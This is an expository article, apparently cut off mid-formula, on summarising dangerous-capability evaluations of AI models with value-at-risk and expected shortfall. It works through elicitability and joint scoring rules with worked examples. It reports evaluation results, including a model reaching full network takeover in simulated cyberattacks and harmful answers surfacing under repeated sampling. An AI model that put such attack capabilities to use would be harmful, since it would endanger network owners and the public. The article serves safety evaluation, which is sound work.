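# Reporting the tails of dangerous-capability evaluations: scoring quantiles and tail means together

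## Quantiles and tail means of an evaluation result

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as planning the production of a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. AI developers and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release, and publish the results in model reports or system cards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for these documents in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, arguing that governments and other outsiders need the results to avoid too much or too little caution. The tests take several forms. In a benchmark, the model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red-teaming, people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In a human uplift study, people attempt a task with or without the model's help, and the uplift is the difference between the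 two groups' results.

An evaluation of any of these kinds yields many numbers, one per run, question or participant, but readers mostly see an average. Averages mislead when a few outcomes cause most of the harm. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI, a British government body), describes an April 2026 test in which an Anthropic model attempted a simulated attack on a corporate network ten times. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average, about two thirds of the attack. Three of the ten attempts ended in full takeover of the network, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. A reader who saw only the average would miss the three takeovers, which matter to an attacker who can make ten attempts.

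The number of queries a deployed model answers adds to the problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model produces one harmful answer a day on average, but an evaluation of a few thousand queries would almost certainly find none.

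### Two meanings of "elicitation"

AI evaluators and statisticians use the word "elicitation" for unrelated things. Capability elicitation means trying to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or more computing time. An evaluation that does too little of it will understate the danger. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Even at the network test's generous limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the model's results were still improving, and AISI expected further gains with a larger budget.

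In statistics, to elicit a quantity is to get a forecaster to report it honestly. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) describes forecasters who report some property of an uncertain outcome, such as its mean. Once the outcome is known, a scoring function computes a penalty from the report and the outcome. If lower penalties earn higher rewards, forecasters will choose the report with the lowest expected penalty, so the scoring function should make the expected penalty lowest when they report what they believe. A property is elicitable if such a function exists for it.

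*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour, which belongs with the AI sense of "elicitation". From here on, we always call the AI sense "capability elicitation" and use "elicitable" only in its statistical sense.

### What the tail runs over

A tail figure such as "the worst 5%" is meaningful only with a reference distribution, which is the stated population of tasks, attempts, people or queries over which an evaluator computes the figure. At least five candidates are in use or under discussion.

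The most familiar kind of tail is taken over tasks. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, gives each prompt one risk score and examines the worst 5% of prompts. A tail can also be taken over repeated attempts at the same prompt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models. They took one answer to each question with randomness switched off, then 10,000 answers to each with it on. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions in the single-answer test. After 10,000 attempts per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%.

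In an uplift trial the population is the participants, and the "worst" outcome is the best performance on the dangerous task. People differ a good deal in what they get out of a model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large randomised trial of novices in a physical laboratory, access to a model reduced the time and number of attempts participants needed for cell culture, but 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to analyse. Trials of this sort are also small for estimating tails. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 47 participants for its coding tasks and 10 for its written ones, so the worst 5% would be two or three people for the coding tasks and less than one for the written ones.

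Deployment queries are a fourth population, and the closest to what happens after release. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that each query produces a particular bad behaviour, then study the top 1/n of those chances, since a deployment of n queries will contain about one query from that group. The last candidate is the amount of harm, in lives or money. Ziosi and colleagues list value-at-risk and CVaR among the measures that a risk analyst can compute from a probability distribution of consequences, though they find little research on risk measures for advanced AI. Rare and severe events have little or no historical record, so much of such a distribution would have to come from expert judgement.

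The same model can look very different under each of these. For Mythos Preview, the worst fifth of attempts at the 32-step attack consists entirely of full takeovers. But the model could not complete AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower. If we draw attempts equally from both networks, only 15% end in full takeover, so the worst fifth includes some failures. The tail over people would depend on who was directing the model, which had explicit instructions and network access in the test. Even the worst 5% of all deployment queries might be harmless, because most requests have nothing to do with attacking networks. The tail over amounts of harm would depend on the victims' defences, which the simulated networks mostly lacked.

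The results also depend on the model version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, conclude that a tail probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. They generated prompts by a repeatable procedure that maps random numbers onto the vocabulary of a second model, and estimated how often the model under test gave extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model. An artificial distribution like this one is useful for comparing models if everyone uses the same one, but Eshra and colleagues warn that it does not give the rate of the behaviour in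 real use.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The outcome, or loss, X is the number that an evaluator records for one run, person, query or event. From here on, a larger outcome is a more dangerous one. The level α is the fraction of outcomes below the tail, and 1 − α is the tail share, so at α = 0.95 the tail is the worst 5% of outcomes.

Two numbers summarise the tail. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, define them as follows.

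VaR_α = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

ES_α = (1/(1−α)) ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the α-quantile, the smallest value that at least a share α of outcomes do not exceed. Expected shortfall (ES), or the tail mean, is the average of all the quantiles above level α. Brehmer describes VaR as the least loss in the worst 1 − α of cases and ES as the expected loss in those cases. ES is never smaller than VaR at the same level, because every quantile in the average is at least as large as the α-quantile.

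ES has other names, including conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and average value-at-risk, but their definitions do not always match. *SHARP* uses the mean of all outcomes at or above VaR. This equals the average of quantiles for continuous outcomes, but the two can differ when many outcomes equal VaR.

Both measures come from finance, where regulators use them to set the capital that banks must hold. The international Basel standards use levels of 0.99 for VaR and 0.975 for ES. Nolde and Ziegel note that these levels give similar figures when losses follow a normal distribution (about 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean). AI evaluators have no particular reason to copy these levels, and with ten runs, the tail at 0.99 would be a tenth of one run.

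Sign conventions differ between papers, so a reader should check them before using a formula. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, treat low outcomes as bad, so their ES averages the lowest quantiles and their α is a small number such as 0.025. Converting their formulas requires reversing the sign of the outcomes and of the reported figures, and replacing α with 1 − α. Brehmer also works at the low end but puts a minus sign in the definitions, so the reported figures need no change. Conventions vary in work on AI too. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026), which deals with language-model agents, averages the return over a worst fraction of runs, where a low return is bad. If an evaluation gives 100 to the safest behaviour, the evaluator should subtract each score from 100 before applying the definitions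 above.

### Two models with the same tail mean

Suppose an evaluator scores runs from 0, for no progress on a dangerous task, to 100, for complete success. Model A and Model B each have ten possible runs, all equally likely. Each model's ten runs are its whole reference distribution, so there is no estimation error. At a level of 0.8, each model's tail is its worst two runs.

| | Scores of the ten runs | Average | VaR at 0.8 | ES at 0.8 |
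|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 (eight times), 10, 90 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Model B | 40 (eight times), 50, 50 | 42 | 40 | 50 |

Eight of Model A's ten runs score no higher than 0, which is exactly the required share of 0.8, so VaR is 0. (Any number between 0 and 10 would split the runs in the same way, and VaR is defined as the smallest.) Above level 0.8, the quantile is 10 for the first half of the tail and 90 for the second, so ES is (0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 90) / 0.2 = 50. Eight of Model B's runs score no higher than 40, so VaR is 40. Every quantile above level 0.8 is 50, so ES is also 50.

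Models A and B both have an ES of 50, but whether they are equally dangerous depends on what the scores mean. If an attack succeeds at a score of 80, Model A succeeds once in ten runs and Model B never does. If a score of 35 is enough to give a novice useful help, Model B provides it every time and Model A once in ten. The two models call for different precautions, but someone who sees only ES would conclude that they are equally dangerous.

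VaR alone is also misleading. Model A's VaR is 0, which makes the model look harmless, and it would still be 0 if the worst run had scored 20 or 100 instead of 90. The average is no better, since it is 10 for Model A and 42 for Model B, which makes Model B look clearly more dangerous and doesn't show that one of Model A's runs scored 90.

With both numbers, the reader learns where the tail starts and how bad it is on average. The gap between them is 50 for Model A and 10 for Model B, so Model A's tail is much worse than its starting point suggests. The two numbers do not describe the tail completely. A model with eight runs at 0 and two at 50 has the same VaR and ES as Model A, yet none of its runs scores above 50.

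### Why score a tail figure at all

A tail figure in a model report summarises past runs, but people read it for what it implies about future ones. The report comes out before or at release, and more attempts, more users and far more queries follow. Read this way, the figure is a forecast that we can check against later outcomes.

This idea already appears in AI safety research. McCaslin and colleagues propose a standard under which developers would predict near-term performance and say what results would falsify their conclusions. Ziosi and colleagues note that an established risk-assessment standard stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. Jones and colleagues did something similar for language models when they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, then checked the forecasts against the larger set. In the misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts fell within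 a factor of ten of the true risk. Banks routinely make such comparisons, which they call backtesting.

A score puts a number on the comparison, so an outsider can rank a developer's forecast against an independent evaluator's, or find out which of two forecasting methods does better over time. Scoring also changes incentives. A developer that wants to release a model has some reason to report a low tail figure, and if nobody scores the report, it faces no penalty for a figure that is too low. Figures that are too high should be penalized too, because a forecaster who always predicts catastrophe tells the reader very little.

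The check is fair only if the later outcomes come from the reference distribution named in the forecast. A forecast about repeated attempts at one simulated network supports no definite conclusion about incidents in the world, and a forecast for one version of Mythos Preview does not apply to the next. A single outcome is also very weak evidence of whether a forecast was right. A reported VaR of 0 for Model A is correct, yet one run in ten will still score 90. Scoring therefore uses the average penalty over many outcomes, and it works only if the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. Scoring functions with that property exist for quantiles. Fissler and colleagues explain that none exists for ES alone, although some exist for ES and VaR together.

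## Which statistics can be scored, and why a tail mean alone cannot

A scoring function rewards honest reports only if it suits the statistic that the evaluator asked for. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the exact condition. Let S(r, x) be the penalty for a report r when the outcome is x, and let T(F) be the statistic of interest, such as the mean or the 0.95-quantile, when the outcome X has distribution F. A scoring function is consistent for T if

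E S(T(F), X) ≤ E S(r, X)

for every report r and every distribution F in some stated class. In words, no report has a lower expected penalty than the true value. The function is strictly consistent if, in addition, every false report has a higher expected penalty than the true value. Only the strict version is of much use, because a function that charges every report the same penalty is consistent for every statistic, as Brehmer points out. A statistic is elicitable, relative to the class, if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it.

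### Scores for a mean and for a quantile

Squared error, (r − x)², works for the mean. Write μ for the mean of X and split the error r − X into (r − μ) + (μ − X). After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because X − μ averages to zero. This leaves

E(r − X)² = (r − μ)² + E(X − μ)².

The last term is the variance of X, which the forecaster cannot change. The first term is zero at r = μ and positive everywhere else. Model A from the previous section (eight runs at 0, one at 10 and one at 90) has a mean of 10 and a variance of 720. The expected penalty is 720 for a report of 10, 820 for a report of 0, and 2,320 for a report of 50, the model's ES at level 0.8. Even the perfect report has a large penalty, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another report on the same outcomes.

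Squared error needs a finite variance. Scores between 0 and 100 always have one, but harm counted in lives or money may not if rare events can be enormous. Brehmer avoids this requirement with a wider family, S(r, x) = −f(r) − f′(r)(x − r), where f is any strictly convex function. Choosing f(r) = r² gives squared error, except for a term that does not depend on the report, and other choices of f need only a finite mean. Gneiting credits Savage (1971) with showing that, under some smoothness conditions, every consistent score for the mean has this form.

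For a quantile, the penalty has to treat high and low outcomes differently. Suppose an evaluator charges a for each point by which the outcome exceeds the report, and b for each point by which it falls short. Now raise the report r by a tiny amount h. If the outcome is at or below r, which has probability F(r), the penalty grows by bh. If the outcome is above r, which has probability 1 − F(r), the penalty shrinks by ah. Raising the report therefore pays as long as bF(r) is smaller than a(1 − F(r)), and stops paying when F(r) reaches a/(a + b). To make the forecaster stop at the α-quantile, set a = α and b = 1 − α:

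S(r, x) = α(x − r) if x > r, and (1 − α)(r − x) if x ≤ r.

This is the pinball loss. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (Ince, Moresco and colleagues, 2025) gives it and squared error as the classical examples of scores that elicit a statistic. At α = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median. At α = 0.95, an outcome one point above the report adds 19 times as much to the loss as an outcome one point below, so a developer who reports a low VaR incurs a large penalty for each dangerous run that exceeds it.

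For Model A at level 0.8, any report from 0 to 10 has an expected pinball loss of 8. The expected loss is 9 for a report of 20 and 12 for a report of 50. The minimum is flat between 0 and 10 because every number in that range is a 0.8-quantile in the wider sense. When a distribution has a single α-quantile, only that quantile minimizes the expected loss.

The pinball loss also belongs to a family of losses for which the best report is the α-quantile. Replacing r and x in the formula with g(r) and g(x), for any strictly increasing function g, gives another member of the family, because g preserves the order of the outcomes.

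### Scores that reward the wrong number

An evaluator who picks a score because it looks sensible may be asking for a statistic that nobody intended. Suppose the rate of some harmful behaviour turns out to be 1 per 100,000 queries in nine cases out of ten and 100 per 100,000 in the tenth, giving a mean of 10.9 per 100,000. Because rates like these span orders of magnitude, the evaluator averages the absolute errors on a logarithmic scale.

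| Forecast (per 100,000) | Average absolute log error (base 10) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 980 |
| 10.9 | 1.03 | 882 |

On the log scale, the forecaster who reports the correct mean scores five times worse than the one who reports 1, even though the forecast of 1 leaves out the tenth case, which accounts for 92% of the expected harmful answers. Absolute log error is a good score for eliciting the median, which is 1 here, because it is twice the pinball loss at level 0.5 with g as the logarithm.

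Jones and colleagues counted how many of their query forecasts landed within a factor of ten of the truth. Scoring by that count would favour yet another answer here. A forecast of exactly 10 is within a factor of ten of both possible rates, so it would never miss, while the correct mean of 10.9 would miss nine times in ten. The count is a reasonable description of how close a set of forecasts came, but it would be a poor basis for rewarding people who were asked for a mean.

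Gneiting shows the same problem in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean for each day. Two others ignore the data, one always predicting 5 and the other always predicting 0.05. Under squared error the informed forecaster wins, with an average error of 5.07 against 22.73 for the constant forecast of 5 and 7.61 for the constant forecast of 0.05. Under absolute error the constant forecast of 0.05 wins narrowly, by 0.96 to 0.97, and under absolute percentage error it wins by a factor of about 18. When the evaluator divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, the constant forecast of 5 wins. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer who always reports negligible risk is like the forecaster who always predicts 0.05, and could beat an honest, well-informed competitor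 under a badly matched score.

Gneiting advises evaluators, in advance, either to announce the scoring function, so that forecasters can work out the best report, or to name a statistic and use a score that is consistent for it. An evaluator who wants a forecast of ES would naturally name ES, but no score is consistent for ES alone.

### The mixture test

The reason involves mixtures of distributions. In a mixture of F and G, a coin, possibly biased, is tossed for each run, and the outcome comes from F if it lands heads and from G if it lands tails. Mixtures are common in evaluation. A reference distribution that pools two kinds of task is a mixture, and so is the belief of a forecaster who does not know which of two models a developer will release.

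If a statistic is elicitable and has the same value t for F and for G, then it must also have the value t for every mixture of them. Statisticians express this by saying that an elicitable statistic has convex level sets, a level set being all the distributions that share one value. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a proof of a few lines. Let S be strictly consistent for the statistic, and let p be the probability of drawing from F. The expected penalty under the mixture is a weighted average:

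E_mix S(r, X) = p E_F S(r, X) + (1 − p) E_G S(r, X).

Reporting t minimizes both terms on the right, so it also minimizes their sum. Because S is strictly consistent, only the true value for the mixture minimizes that sum, so the true value is t.

The mean passes this test, since mixing two distributions with a mean of 10 always gives a mean of 10. Quantiles pass too. If at least 80% of outcomes are at or below q under both F and G, the same is true under the mixture, and if fewer than 80% are at or below any smaller number under both, that is also true under the mixture. A statistic that fails the test cannot be scored, but passing does not guarantee that a score exists. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, give the example of the mode (the most likely value), which has convex level sets but is not elicitable.

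ES fails this test because mixing two models with the same ES can produce a different ES. Model A and Model B (eight runs at 40 and two at 50) both have an ES of 50 at level 0.8. An equal mixture of the two is equivalent to a pool of twenty equally likely runs. The worst fifth of the pool is four runs, with scores of 90, 50, 50 and 40, so the mixture's ES is their average, 57.5.

Suppose there were a strictly consistent score for ES. For Model A's runs and for Model B's runs, a report of 50 would have a lower expected penalty than a report of 57.5, because 50 is correct for each. Then 50 would also have the lower expected penalty for the mixture, where the correct answer is 57.5, so a developer would do better by understating the tail. This problem affects any proposed score, because the argument relies only on the mixture's expected penalty being an average of the expected penalties for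 the two models.

Models A and B follow the pattern of the counterexample in Gneiting's proof, which works at any level α. Gneiting notes that replacing each fixed score with a narrow continuous distribution around it gives a similar example, so the problem does not depend on repeated scores.

### Why mixing raises the tail mean

In the example, each model contributes two runs to its own tail: 90 and 10 for Model A, 50 and 50 for Model B. These four runs average 50. In the pooled tail, one of Model B's runs of 40 replaces Model A's run of 10, which adds 30 points to the total and 7.5 to the average. Because the pooled tail takes the worst runs from either model, its average is always at least as bad as that of the separate tails combined.

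*On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (Tselishchev, 2019) proves that, in general, the ES of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate ES figures, with equality when the quantiles coincide. So an evaluator who averages the tail means of separate groups of tasks in this way will never overstate the tail mean of the pool and will often understate it.

This may surprise people who know ES from finance, where it has a reputation for favouring diversification. But diversifying and mixing are different operations. A bank that splits its money between two assets averages their outcomes, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on the other. Similarly, if an evaluator ran Models A and B in independent pairs and recorded each pair's average score, the ES of those averages would be 46, which is below 50. In a mixture, each run comes wholly from one model or the other, so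 a score of 90 is not averaged with a lower one.

A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev explains why ES behaves like this. Write (X − v)₊ for the amount by which the outcome exceeds a threshold v, or zero if it does not. Then

ES_α = min over v of [ v + E(X − v)₊ / (1 − α) ].

The expression in brackets, v + (x − v)₊ / (1 − α), is the pinball loss for a report v divided by 1 − α, plus the outcome x. The added x does not depend on v, so the best v is still the α-quantile, or VaR. At that v, E(X − v)₊ / (1 − α) is the average excess over VaR across the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. Adding VaR gives the average of those outcomes, which is ES. As a check, Model A has a mean of 10 and a lowest expected pinball loss of 8, which gives an ES of 10 + 8/0.2 = 50.

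The value of the bracketed expression at four thresholds shows where the mixture gains its extra 7.5 points.

| Threshold v | Model A | Model B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 210 | 130 |
| 10 | 50 | 170 | 110 |
| 40 | 65 | 50 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 70 | 50 | 60 |

In every row, the mixture's figure is halfway between the two models' figures, because for a fixed v the expression is an average. But Model A reaches its minimum of 50 at thresholds from 0 to 10, and Model B reaches its minimum of 50 at thresholds from 40 to 50. No single threshold minimizes both, so the mixture's minimum is higher than 50. Because ES is a minimum of averages, it is concave, which means that a mixture's ES is never lower than the average of the separate ES figures. It is strictly higher whenever the two distributions have no α-quantile in common.

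VaR is thus the threshold at which the expected penalty is lowest, and ES is that lowest penalty. A scoring function elicits the report that minimises its expected penalty, so this one elicits VaR and not ES. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls two statistics related in this way a "Bayes pair". ES is concave in the distribution, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) show in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the same is true of the lowest achievable expected penalty under every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which a forecaster does best by reporting the whole distribution honestly.

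### Variance fails in the same way

The most familiar Bayes pair is the mean and the variance. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, and its lowest value is the variance, as the decomposition above shows. No score can elicit variance alone, because variance fails the mixture test. A model that always scores 0 and a model that always scores 100 both have a variance of zero, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 2,500.

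Forecasts of variance can still be checked. Frongillo and Kash describe the standard solution, which is to ask for two numbers, the mean of X and the mean of X². Squared error elicits both because they are ordinary means. The variance is the second minus the square of the first. In the example, the two numbers are 50 and 5,000, so the variance is 5,000 − 50² = 2,500. Anyone who knows the mean and the variance can also recover the mean of X², so either pair gives the same information.

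The same method does not quite work for ES. ES averages the outcomes in the tail, but where the tail starts depends on the distribution, so no fixed transformation of X has ES as its mean. For some years it was unclear whether scoring ES together with VaR would help. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved that it does in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*.

### A result in four stages

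The mixture test comes from Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, which was about giving people incentives to forecast costs accurately. Osband never published the thesis, but Gneiting calls it fundamental. Researchers still use the test to sort candidate risk measures. For example, *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) applies it to generalised quantiles, only some of which pass.

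Stefan Weber found in 2006 that ES has non-convex level sets. According to Ziegel, he was studying whether risk assessments made at different dates are consistent with one another, and he showed that this is closely related to the mixture test. Models A and B illustrate the connection. Suppose a forecaster will learn tomorrow which of the two models a developer has released, and today thinks each equally likely. The correct ES today is 57.5, even though the forecaster already knows it will be 50 tomorrow, whichever model was released.

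Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008, in work on the incentives of forecasters. Gneiting then brought these lines of work together in a paper that circulated from 2009 and appeared in a statistics journal in 2011. The paper proved that ES is not elicitable and suggested that this might partly explain why so little had been written on evaluating ES forecasts. Bank regulators were then considering whether to replace VaR with ES, and the paper started a dispute over whether a bank's ES figures could be backtested at all. Part of the answer, given in *Higher order elicitability* (Ziegel, 2017), is that elicitability matters for ranking forecasters but is irrelevant to testing whether one forecaster's figures are calibrated.

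### What the result leaves open

Whether the theorem applies depends on the class of distributions considered. Gneiting proves it for any class that includes all distributions with finitely many possible outcomes, or all finite mixtures of continuous distributions on bounded ranges. Ziegel shows that no score exists even for the class of distributions with only two possible outcomes, which may be any two numbers. This result carries over to every larger class that contains it, so an evaluator who is unwilling to assume much about the shape of the outcomes cannot avoid it.

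ES can be scored alone under strong assumptions about the distribution. Suppose everyone agreed that scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Then ES at level 0.975 would always be the mean plus 23.4, and the evaluator could elicit it by subtracting 23.4 from the report and applying squared error. This method is valid only if the assumption holds. For Model A, the same score would elicit 33.4, although the model's true ES at that level is 90. The score would test only the mean, because the shape of the tail is assumed, and this defeats the purpose when that shape is in doubt.

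The theorem also assumes that each penalty depends on a single outcome. Evaluators can often run a model many times, so they might compare the reported ES with the tail mean of a batch of later runs. Frongillo and Kash note that a similar approach works for variance, which can be elicited by itself if the score uses several independent outcomes. Half the squared difference between two runs has the variance as its mean, so the score can be the squared error between the reported variance and that quantity.

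Squared error against the tail mean of each batch of runs elicits an ES forecast that is too low. Suppose each batch has five runs and the level is 0.8, so that the tail is the single worst run. Model A's worst run in five is 90 with a probability of about 41%, 10 with a probability of 26% and 0 with a probability of 33%, which averages 39.5. A forecaster who knows that the ES is 50 would do best to report 39.5. For Model B, the best report is 46.7, so two models with the same ES would appear to differ, and the one capable of scoring 90 would appear safer. This is again because of concavity. Each batch gets the threshold that suits its own runs, which makes the batch figures too low on average. Larger batches reduce the error, but the evaluator needs enough runs for each batch's tail to contain a good number of them.

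A more promising exception is the case where all the distributions share a known quantile q. Mixing raised the ES of Models A and B because their quantiles differed. Model C, with eight runs at 40, one at 45 and one at 55, has the same VaR (40) and ES (50) as Model B. The worst four runs in a pool of B and C are 55, 50, 50 and 45, which still average 50. Among distributions that share q, ES passes the mixture test and can easily be scored with the squared error against an adjusted outcome, q + (x − q)₊ / (1 − α), where x is the original outcome. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the mean of the adjusted outcome is exactly ES, so this score elicits ES.

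Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice*, call this property conditional elicitability. A forecaster first reports the quantile, which the pinball loss can score. The evaluator then treats that quantile as given and scores the tail mean as an ordinary average of the outcomes above it. Emmer and colleagues recommend this split for checking a complicated forecasting method in parts, but warn that it may not lead to the best choice of method.

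Because nobody knows the true quantile, each forecaster is scored against a threshold they chose themselves. Suppose two people forecast Model A at level 0.8. The first reports the truth, a VaR of 0 and an ES of 50. The adjusted outcomes are 0 for eight runs, 50 for one and 450 for the last, so the expected squared error is 18,000. The second reports 100 for both numbers. No run exceeds 100, so every adjusted outcome is exactly 100 and the expected squared error is zero. The second forecaster has a higher pinball loss, 18 compared with 8, but the honest forecaster still has a much higher total when the two penalties are added. Scoring the parts in sequence therefore cannot replace a joint score, in which misreporting either number always raises the expected total.

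## How adding a quantile makes the tail mean scorable

The squared error in the last example failed because the forecaster could manipulate the adjusted outcome. Call the adjusted outcome z, and let v be the VaR that the forecaster reports:

z = v + (x − v)₊ / (1 − α)

If the forecaster reports an ES of e, the squared error (e − z)² contains z², so its average depends on the variance of z as well as its mean. The forecaster can reduce that variance by raising v.

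A joint score can avoid this by using z only to the first power, so that only its mean matters. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the mean of z is lowest when v is the quantile, and its lowest value is ES. The score should therefore charge more for a higher z, which gives the forecaster a reason to report the right v, and it should make the mean of z the best choice of e. When ES is positive, this score does both:

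S(v, e; x) = log e + [v + (x − v)₊/(1 − α)]/e − 1

The expression in square brackets is z, and the logarithm is natural. *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* (Patton, Ziegel and Chen, 2017) uses this score, with the signs reversed, to fit and compare forecasts of stock-market losses.

### Why the honest report has the lowest penalty

Write m(v) for the mean of z when the forecaster reports v. The expected penalty is then log e + m(v)/e − 1.

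For any positive e the forecaster reports, the expected penalty is lowest at the v that minimizes m(v). This v is the α-quantile, where m(v) equals ES.

That leaves log e + ES/e − 1, which depends only on e. Its slope is 1/e − ES/e², or (e − ES)/e². The slope is negative when e is below ES and positive when e is above it, so the only minimum is at e = ES. The expected penalty for the honest report is log ES. (The −1 in the score is there to give this tidy value and has no effect on comparisons.)

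Whether the quantile is unique affects only the choice of v. If a distribution has several α-quantiles, they all give the same m(v) and so score equally well, but ES is still the only best e. Models A and B both have several quantiles at level 0.8, because exactly eight of their ten runs lie below the tail. For Model B (eight runs at 40 and two at 50), any VaR from 40 to 50 gets the same expected penalty. At level 0.75, its only quantile is 40. An evaluator with a small set of equally likely runs can avoid ties by choosing a level that does not fall exactly between two runs.

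The next table gives the average penalty for four reports on Model B at level 0.8, where the true VaR is 40 and the true ES is 50.

| Reported VaR | Reported ES | Mean of z | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 50 | 3.91 |
| 40 | 80 | 50 | 4.01 |
| 0 | 50 | 210 | 7.11 |
| 0 | 210 | 210 | 5.35 |

For the honest report, z is 40 in eight runs and 40 + 10/0.2 = 90 in the other two, so its mean is 50. The average penalty is log 50 + 50/50 − 1 = 3.91. Overstating ES by 30 points adds 0.10 to the penalty. Reporting a VaR of 0 adds 3.20, because it raises the mean of z to 210.

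The joint score also penalizes the forecaster who got a squared error of zero by reporting 100 for both of Model A's figures. That report now averages 4.61, compared with 3.91 for the true figures.

### What a wrong tail mean costs

Suppose the VaR is right and the reported ES is k times the true one. Compared with reporting the true ES, this adds log k + 1/k − 1 to the expected penalty, whatever the true ES is. Reporting half the true ES adds 0.307 and reporting double adds 0.193. The gap widens for larger errors, with a tenfold understatement adding 6.70 and a tenfold overstatement adding 1.40. An error of 10% in either direction adds only about 0.005, so it would take many outcomes to tell two good forecasts apart.

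For dangerous capabilities, it seems appropriate to penalize understatement more heavily than overstatement. This doesn't give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because an honest report still has the lowest expected penalty.

But an understated report can look good for a long time. For example, Model A's true VaR and ES are 0 and 50, and we can compare the true report with one that halves ES to 25.

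| Outcome of the run | Penalty for an ES of 50 | Penalty for an ES of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (eight runs in ten) | 2.91 | 2.22 |
| 10 (one run in ten) | 3.91 | 4.22 |
| 90 (one run in ten) | 11.91 | 20.22 |
| Average | 3.91 | 4.22 |

The understated report has the lower penalty in eight runs out of ten, but its average penalty is higher because of the run that scores 90. A developer who understates the tail could therefore have the lower total penalty after a short series of tests that includes no bad run.

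### Why separate scores do not add up to a joint score

VaR and ES cannot be scored by the simpler method of giving each its own scoring function and adding the penalties, because ES is not elicitable on its own. Fissler and Ziegel show that this method works for any set of statistics that are each elicitable on their own, such as two different quantiles.

A sum of separate scores, S₁(v; x) + S₂(e; x), cannot be strictly consistent for the pair of VaR and ES. If it were, then with v fixed at the true VaR, only S₂ would vary with the forecast, so its average would have to be lowest at the true ES. S₂ would then be a strictly consistent score for ES alone, which the mixture test rules out.

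The term z/e in the joint score links the two reports, which lets the score handle the equal mixture of Models A and B, which has a VaR of 40 and an ES of 57.5. With v fixed at 40, the best e is the ordinary mean of z, which is 57.5, and means pass the mixture test. On the mixture, the correct report of 40 and 57.5 has an average score of 4.052, which is better than the 4.062 for a report of 40 and 50.

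A drawback of the link is that correcting the ES can make the total penalty worse when the VaR is wrong. In the last two rows of the Model B table, a forecaster who wrongly reports a VaR of 0 gets a lower penalty with an ES of 210 than with the true ES of 50. In general, the best e for a given v is m(v), which is above the true ES whenever v is wrong.

VaR does not have this problem. In *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that moving the VaR figure v further from the true quantile on the same side always raises the expected penalty, whether the ES figure e stays fixed or the forecaster picks the best e for each v. An evaluator can therefore treat a good joint score as support for the pair of figures, but cannot use it to judge the ES figure alone.

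The result makes VaR and ES a counterexample to two earlier claims. Fissler and Ziegel point out that it contradicts a claim in Osband's thesis that if a set of statistics includes a quantile, every strictly consistent score for the set must split into a score for the quantile and a score for the rest. It also disproves Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that a statistic that is not elicitable can belong to an elicitable set only if the set can be converted one-to-one into statistics that are each elicitable separately, as the mean and variance can.

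### Fissler and Ziegel's theorem

The log score is one member of a large family. In the notation used here, and after dividing by 1 − α, Nolde and Ziegel give the family as

S(v, e; x) = G₁(v) + 1{x > v}(G₁(x) − G₁(v))/(1 − α) + H(e) + G₂(e)(z − e),

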